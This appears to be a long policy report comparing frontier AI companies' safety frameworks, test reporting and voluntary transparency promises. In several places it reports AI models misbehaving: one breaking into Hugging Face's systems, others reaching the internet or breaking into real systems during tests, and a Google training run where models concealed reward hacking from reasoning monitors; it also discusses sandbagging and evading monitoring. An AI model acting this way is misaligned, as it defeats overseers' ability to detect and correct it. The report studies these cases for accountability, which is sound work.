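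An outsider would struggle to show that this broke the promise. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to approve them. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, though it did not commit to doing so. That update doesn't seem to have happened in time, since OpenAI was still rewriting the document in mid-August and no new version seems to have appeared before it rated Astra.

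OpenAI told reporters that it was replacing the framework because models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to turn this into firm rules.

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the fullest account of its new practice, on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the details. During research, OpenAI relies on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Once staff or customers use the model more freely, it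 relies more on the model's own good behaviour, along with filters and monitoring. If the evidence for safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

The November account is more concrete than the 2025 framework in places. For example, it states that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But outsiders cannot test this, and the account describes OpenAI's current practices, which the company can change more easily than a published commitment. OpenAI's latest known pause also had little to do with capability thresholds. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because one of them had gained limited access to the internet.

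### Seven frameworks compared

METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the policies had much the same structure, including capability thresholds, protection of the model's files from theft, safeguards on use, and conditions for stopping. METR first proposed this kind of policy, so it is not a detached observer.

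The table below uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The other five rows describe documents published in 2025, and later versions may differ.

| Company | How precise are the thresholds? | What happens when a model crosses one? | May the company relax safeguards because of a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly descriptions; numbers only for automated research | Planned safeguards apply and Anthropic reports on the risk; no automatic halt | Yes: it does not promise to meet its industry standard alone |
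| OpenAI | Mostly descriptions; numbers only for AI that improves AI | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until it has set a standard | Yes, on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Descriptions of "critical capability levels" | A review of the safety case before release, with recommended levels of security | Yes: some protections may depend on whether others adopt them |
| Meta | Descriptions of attacks that a model might make possible | No release at High; development stops at Critical | Indirectly: the top level covers only attacks that its model "uniquely" enables |
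| Microsoft | A scale from low to critical | Stronger safeguards, and a pause if they are not enough | Indirectly: it counts only the help a model adds to tools already available |
| Amazon | Descriptions of three capabilities | No release without suitable safeguards | Indirectly: for weapons and hacking, it counts only help beyond public tools |
| xAI | Numerical scores on a few tests | General safeguards | No clear rule |

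The indirect clauses may matter more than the explicit ones. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen. If a company counts only the help its own model adds to what is already available, its next model may add very little and stay below the threshold, even though it is just as dangerous. OpenAI largely avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons similarly uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

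OpenAI's explicit clause is also fairly strict. The company may lower its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revision that introduced this clause. An outsider could at least catch OpenAI if it relaxed its safeguards without announcing it, whereas a company using a moving baseline may not have to announce anything.

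### A weaker promise and a stricter rule

The most important weakening came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The 2024 version already allowed an exception if a rival had crossed a threshold without similar safeguards. The 2026 version made competition between companies central to the policy and left no general duty to pause.

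Anthropic argued that if one company paused while the others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company accepted that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as more open, because it added regular risk reports and public safety goals.

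Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change was understandable but worrying. He said that without fixed points at which the company must act, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

The remaining promises to delay have a larger gap. Anthropic says it will delay as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if a close rival is careless, which is when pausing would most hurt Anthropic's competitive position. In that case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its argument about careless rivals may be right, but every other developer can say the same about Anthropic.

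Companies sometimes narrow a standard shortly before they have to meet it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later, it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Anthropic explained that weapons makers were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal one, and that few employees could manage a theft. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

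OpenAI tightened its monitoring rules in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had made a new monitoring system compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system checks the model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed.

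OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The rule came after the accident it might have prevented. It also relies on judging how capable a model is, which OpenAI had just got wrong.

### What the grades measure

Several groups have graded the frameworks. The most detailed study is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

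The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, set a clear threshold for pausing development, or explained how the company would look for risks nobody had yet thought of. In July 2025, SaferAI rated Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%.

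The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index used 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, harm from current models, and corporate governance. Its expert reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

The SaferAI score measures what a company has written down, which is only loosely connected to how safely it behaves. OpenAI had the second-highest score of the five, and a year later one of its models broke into another company's systems while running without any monitoring. Anthropic, which scored highest, then found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests. These incidents do not show that good frameworks are useless, because the two companies build some of the most capable models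 and may be more willing to look for such incidents and report them.

A grade can also reward a promise that the company would not keep. Anthropic's original commitment to pause would earn points for clarity, and its 2026 policy would probably lose them. But if Anthropic was never going to stop while its rivals continued, the new policy describes more accurately what the company would do. The Future of Life Institute's broader index partly avoids this problem by covering conduct as well as policies, although it still relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

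The grades are most useful as a measure of how much a framework lets outsiders check. A low score usually means that a company could behave badly without contradicting anything it had published. Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing bad behavior by a company with a high score.

### The short framework that satisfies the law

The framework that xAI published to comply with California's law is brief and general, as Bullock complained. An earlier version, from August 2025, shows that including numbers isn't enough to solve this problem. For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 5% of forbidden questions. For the risk of losing control of a model, it required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

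Anyone with access to the model and the test questions could check these figures, which makes them more precise than most of Anthropic's thresholds. They are also very easy to meet. If a model answered 5% of forbidden questions at random, someone who asked twenty such questions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether the model could escape human control, because MASK does not test that ability.

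A short framework like this one still has some value, because journalists can quote it and California can hold the company to it. But the law mainly requires companies to keep their own promises, so Anthropic and OpenAI take on more legal risk with every specific commitment they add to the documents it covers, while xAI can avoid that risk by leaving its framework short.

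## Test results and what a published evaluation shows

A capability threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has reached it. Companies judge this mainly by running capability evaluations, but a score alone does not show that a model is safe to release. The company has to choose a task that stands in for the real danger, get the model to do its best at the task, and decide what the result means. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look harmless.

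### How a test works

Because nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist release a virus, testers start with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and what they would have to do. They identify the steps that would stop most people and write tasks that need the same skills.

The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, built a test in which an AI model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but still pass the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports Mythos 5.1's results. The test covers ten viruses and grades each design on five criteria. Anthropic had decided that it would be concerned if a model met all five criteria for all ten viruses. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one virus. However,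 the company puts little weight on this result, because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not produce a working virus and fail some that might. It plans to drop the test.

Other evaluations are closer to exams. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. In longer tasks, a model works through a whole process with software tools. Some evaluations study people using the model. In "red teaming", experts try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it.

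The testers also have to choose which version of the model to test. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly, so developers often use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. They give it tools, time and computing power, and try different instructions. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. Because a model's answers vary, testers usually run each task several times.

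Small changes in a test's set-up can change the results. When Anthropic recently updated the software for its virology questions, two of its models swapped places although neither had changed. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and small gaps between scores published by different companies deserve no more weight.

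### From a score to a decision to release

A company can defend a release by arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or by arguing that safeguards will stop people from using that ability. Anthropic uses both arguments for Mythos 5.1. It assumes that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons, and relies on safeguards such as filters, access controls and protection against theft. For the design of new weapons, it still argues that the model isn't capable enough.

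To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to remove its refusals and push it as hard as a determined attacker would. A low score from a model with its filters on is poor evidence that it lacks the ability, because somebody may later get round the filters. Testers who want to show that the safeguards work have to attack the product that customers will use.

Companies can also set aside a worrying score. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored in the range the company associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between models and had used simulated people as targets.

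The company no longer relies much on its automated tests of AI research either, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Instead it relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it redacted from its public risk report.

Both decisions are defensible, because a test that every new model passes can't show which models are dangerous. But as companies run out of difficult tests, their safety claims depend more on judgements that outsiders cannot repeat. Readers already dispute some of these judgements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of "gaslighting" readers about its threshold for automated research.

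### No successes, and many attempts

Suppose testers give a model the same hacking task 60 times and it fails every time. Its true success rate may be zero, or it may have failed every time by chance. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out success rates above about 5%, but not lower ones.

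When no trial succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The testers would need about 300 trials without a success to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. This approximation is too rough for only eight trials, where the exact limit is 31%.

Attackers can also try more than once. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A system card that reported only the 2% would be accurate, but most readers would probably underestimate the danger.

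These two problems can occur together. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 30% chance of failing all 60 trials. Its developer could then truthfully report no successes, even though an attacker who tried 100 times would probably succeed at least once.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to produce the same biological design whatever instructions they gave it, so 100 attempts might be little better than one. The attacker also has to recognise a success. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked, whereas somebody with 100 virus designs would need a laboratory to find the one that worked. The 87% figure is therefore more realistic for cyberattacks than for biology.

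### A checklist, and one claim to try it on

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. This claim is a good one to check because the company relies on it to keep the model below its next threshold. The table lists what a reader needs to judge such a claim and what Anthropic reported.

| What to look for | Why it matters | What Anthropic reported |
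|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | An earlier version may be less capable than the one released | The final version for the automated tests on new weapons; generally an earlier one for the human tests |
| Safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability | Removed for the human tests, though the model still sometimes refused |
| Elicitation | Attackers may use better tools or more computing power | Time and computing limits for the automated tests; web search and research tools for the human ones |
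| Number of trials | A few failures prove little | Eight attempts for each automated test condition; five teams in a planning exercise |
| Human comparison | A score means little without one | 57 specialists on one automated test; none on the other |
| Result that would count as dangerous | Otherwise the company can explain away any score | A benchmark for each automated test, but no score that would settle the overall claim |
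| Who did the testing | The company wants to release the model | Mostly Anthropic; outside groups designed or graded some tests |

Both automated tests came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, the model received measurements for a set of RNA sequences and had to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had not published the data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The 57 people used for comparison came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic's first benchmark was an average score higher than those of three-quarters of these people, and its second was an average higher than the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first benchmark on both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts also beat the best human at prediction.

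In the other test, the model had to predict which of 1,000 modified versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly. Using only its own reasoning, it did better than a standard program trained on protein sequences, which was the result Anthropic had chosen as notable.

Anthropic calls the automated tests "necessary but insufficient" as signs that a model can design new biology. A model that fails them probably couldn't design a new weapon, but one that passes may still lack other skills. This is sensible, but it means the automated results don't support Anthropic's conclusion, which depends on the human tests.

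In red teaming, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third chemist gave it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. When a few experts disagree this much, a different panel could easily produce different ratings.

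The reviewers' comments are stronger evidence than their scores. Several groups found that the model rarely came up with new ideas and presented optimistic plans until somebody challenged them. Reviewers also recorded scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses that turned out to be guesses. A team that relied on such a model would still need an expert to catch its mistakes.

The planning exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model may have made up for much of the generalists' lack of training. But every team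 had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it helped. It is also easier for a model to replace ordinary specialists than the world's few leading ones.

Another problem is which version of the model the experts used. Anthropic first says that it ran all the evaluations in this part of the card on the final version. Two pages later, it says that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, which most participants in the human tests also used. It suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. If so, the released model is more capable than the one the experts judged. Anthropic says that it saw similar weaknesses in the final version but that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence.

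The testers could also have given the model more resources. In the main RNA test, it had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A million tokens would cost at most $40 at the standard price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes the next version. The human participants had up to three hours, and a few hours of a specialist's time would normally cost far more than $40. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, twice as many tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts by another model. Anthropic did not separate the effect of the extra time from that of the reports.

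Anthropic's claim is probably right, because the reviewers' complaints were consistent and concerned skills needed to design a weapon. The company also restricted the model's help with sensitive biology in case its judgement was wrong. But the deciding evidence came from small groups who mostly used a version that Anthropic did not release. Outside groups helped to build, run or grade particular tests, but Anthropic reports no independent verdict on the claim as a whole. For its claim about automated research, Anthropic did have testing from METR, and it describes METR's findings as consistent with its own.

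### How well companies report their tests

Two projects have examined reporting across several companies. One is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the next edition of the index that Bommasani and colleagues cited in the California Report. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers introduced new questions and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The differences between companies are clearer. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

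The researchers found that companies usually published the results of their capability and risk tests, but often failed to show how a test worked, whether outsiders had taken part, or whether anybody else could repeat it. Companies also said little about whether the test questions had appeared in the model's training data. In most tests, this overlap makes a model look better than it is. In a test of dangerous knowledge, it would make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the omission is less worrying there than missing details about elicitation.

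The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. If that is right, publishing rankings will improve the worst reports more than the average ones.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They wrote it because many reports gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the tests' quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade what developers publish.

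*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others left out. All three did poorly at giving examples of test material and listing the conditions under which testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. These were among the most detailed reports available, so reporting across the industry was probably worse than the comparison suggests. The comparison also predates today's models. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives time limits, token limits and hardware for its newer biology tests, but refers readers to older cards for details of several others.

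STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not the quality of the tests, so a company could meet most of the criteria by describing a weak test in full.

### When a correct result misleads

A well-designed, accurately reported test can still be a poor guide to what a model will do in use. Some models can detect that they are being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because a model that detects the test once may do so every time.

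Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic treats these abilities as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. They also make the absence of visible sandbagging somewhat less reassuring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and sandbagging in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

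A model can also become more capable after release without further training, as users find better instructions and developers connect it to new tools. Anthropic found that such improvements partly fixed Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in biology, although the model still lacked new ideas and had gaps in its knowledge. Test results from the week of release therefore tend to understate what a model will later be able to do.

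OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a product can change. Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its behavioural tests and added the new results to the card. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Updating the card was good practice, but anyone who read only the original version would have missed both changes.

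Sometimes nobody has the right test when a company releases a model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its written reasoning than any other current model that researchers had tested. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

### What Google learned from a training mistake

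The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is a good example of a disclosure other developers can use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, when a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. For instance, a model might change a program so that it passes its tests without fixing the fault.

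Google found that it had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, it studied a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage that Cheng quotes. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

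Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google also looked at a comparable run without the mistake, in which the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change. The figures come from one small run, so the size of the effect may be different in larger models.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other developers can now look for the same mistake in their own training. Readers of system cards can also ask whether a company trained its model to produce clean reasoning, since such training makes that reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour.

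The risk summaries that California requires would not normally include a mistake like this one. Google also risked fairly little by publishing it, because the run it measured was not used in a product. A company that found the same effect in a model it was already selling would have more reason to withhold it.

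## Voluntary promises to publish and how far they were kept

Until 2026, no American or British law required AI companies to publish their safety policies or test results. The public relied on promises the companies had made to governments between July 2023 and May 2024. The leading American companies mostly kept the promise with the firmest deadline, which was to publish a safety framework, but several other signatories never published one. The leading companies were much less reliable about reporting on each new model.

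### What the companies promised

| Promise | Who made it | What they agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, and nine more by July 2024 | Publish a report on each significant new model | None |
| UK request, September 2023 | Six companies, soon joined by a seventh | Publish their safety policies in nine areas | Before the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023 |
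| Bletchley understanding, November 2023 | Leading developers | Let governments test their next models, with no promise to publish the results | Before the models' release |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, and four more later | Publish a safety framework and report on their models | The Paris summit of February 2025 for the framework; none for the reports |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the White House commitments. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to publish a report on every significant new model. Each report would cover the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. A company could leave out findings about dangerous abilities if publishing them would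 be irresponsible.

The promise set no due date for the reports and applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under a literal reading, a company whose new model came second to a rival's did not have to publish anything. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

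Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the September version compared each new model with the same company's best existing one, which closed part of the gap.

Britain asked for less. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked leading developers to describe their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas:

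- capability scaling, meaning plans for stronger safeguards as models improve
- model evaluations and red teaming
- reporting on models and sharing information
- security, including protection of the models' files
- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on AI's risks
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
- controls on training data.

Six companies published their answers on 27 October, and Inflection had added its own by the time of the summit. The companies only had to describe what they did, so even a weak policy would satisfy the request. Also on 27 October, the UK government published a longer list of good practices, which it said was a point of reference that companies did not have to follow.

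At Bletchley Park, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that several participants already thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The agreement concerned government access to models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four developers involved had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access before release.

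The promises made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 were the most detailed. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promised not to develop or release the model.

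The signatories also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, again without setting a date. They said they would explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing the risks.

A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself judged what was disproportionate. It was still supposed to share the details with "trusted actors", such as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For most leading developers that was the United States, although Britain had helped to organise the promise.

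### Who published a framework

METR keeps *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks. The table shows the record of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one by the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, and xAI in draft |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
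| Had no framework in December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

xAI's draft promised a final version within three months, but the company took about six. IBM summarised its existing rules for AI without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered only AI that runs on its devices.

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later. By December 2025, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not. In total, twelve of the twenty signatories had kept the basic promise to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

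Inflection's failure matters less than Mistral's or Z.ai's. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the Seoul summit, so Inflection was hardly a frontier developer when it signed. Mistral and Z.ai have less excuse because both still release large models.

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen just after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade. Much of the disagreement is about the quality of the frameworks, since the Seoul text called for specific thresholds and many companies supplied vague ones.

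By 2026 the companies that had kept the promise were revising their frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

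Anthropic's removal of its general duty to pause appears to conflict with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control. But the company explained the change publicly, as the commitments require when a signatory changes its approach.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI and Mistral received failing grades, as did DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments.

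### How researchers scored the promises

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six policies of October 2023 against the 42 practices the British government had published the same day. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy for strengthening safeguards as its models improved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished one. None of the six would let outsiders examine its training data. The review was rapid, and companies may have lost marks for leaving out practices they had not yet seen.

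Wang and colleagues studied the White House commitments more thoroughly. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The other ten ranged from 53% for IBM to 13% for Apple, and the average for all sixteen was 53%. A zero on a question meant that the researchers had found no public proof, and did not necessarily mean that the company had broken a promise. Apart from the model reports, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of what they were doing.

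The answers on reporting are therefore the fairest test. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. OpenAI, the highest scorer, lost points for how it reported its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arranged to share non-public information with the US government.

Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model files from theft. The study gives this average as both 17% and 22.9%, but its results for individual companies imply 17%. Some secrecy about security is sensible, so this score is probably the least reliable guide to what companies actually did.

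### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a missing report began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any safety results. Google said the model beat its rivals on industry tests by "meaningful margins", and within days had offered it free to hundreds of millions of users.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release, and that Google would publish one when the model was ready for its full launch.

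Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, according to TIME. Readers could not learn how much better the model had become at hacking until then, more than a month after people had started using it.

The new document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google had also declined to tell Fortune whether AISI had taken part, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Google published a longer report in June, but it did not name the testers either.

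On 29 August, PauseAI released an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. They included Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. The letter called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists its demands. The signatories wanted Google to:

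- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that the testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google had given the model to AISI only after releasing it to the public, so AISI's checks could not have affected the decision to release it.

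Critics can most easily show that Google broke its Seoul promise to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved. Google did not give a proper answer for five months, even though journalists had asked. The case that Google published too late is weaker on the wording, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text said when a report was due. But a safety report is much less useful once hundreds of millions of people have the model, and the "experimental" label did not reduce that exposure. AISI also tested the model only after release, contrary to the understanding reached at Bletchley.

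### Other late or missing reports

PauseAI said it had chosen Google partly because Google DeepMind was based in London. Other companies had similar lapses. In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It published the tool's safety report 22 days later, and said it had tested the tool rigorously before release.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. The White House commitments partly support this argument, since they covered only models more powerful overall than those already available. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task, and outsiders can't easily tell without a report.

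Meta published a model card for Llama 4 with about as little detail as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report.

Google and OpenAI both said they had finished their tests before release. If so, testing did not cause the delays in publishing the results. The companies still had to write up the results and approve them for publication, and they chose to release their products first.

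### Why a company might not publish

A simple example shows why companies might fail to publish even when they would all benefit. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to publish a full safety report. A company that publishes loses 3 points through staff time, a later launch and help to competitors. Each report also gives both companies 2 points each, because both can learn from the results and gain if the public trusts the industry more.

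| | Company B publishes | Company B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A publishes** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **Company A does not** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

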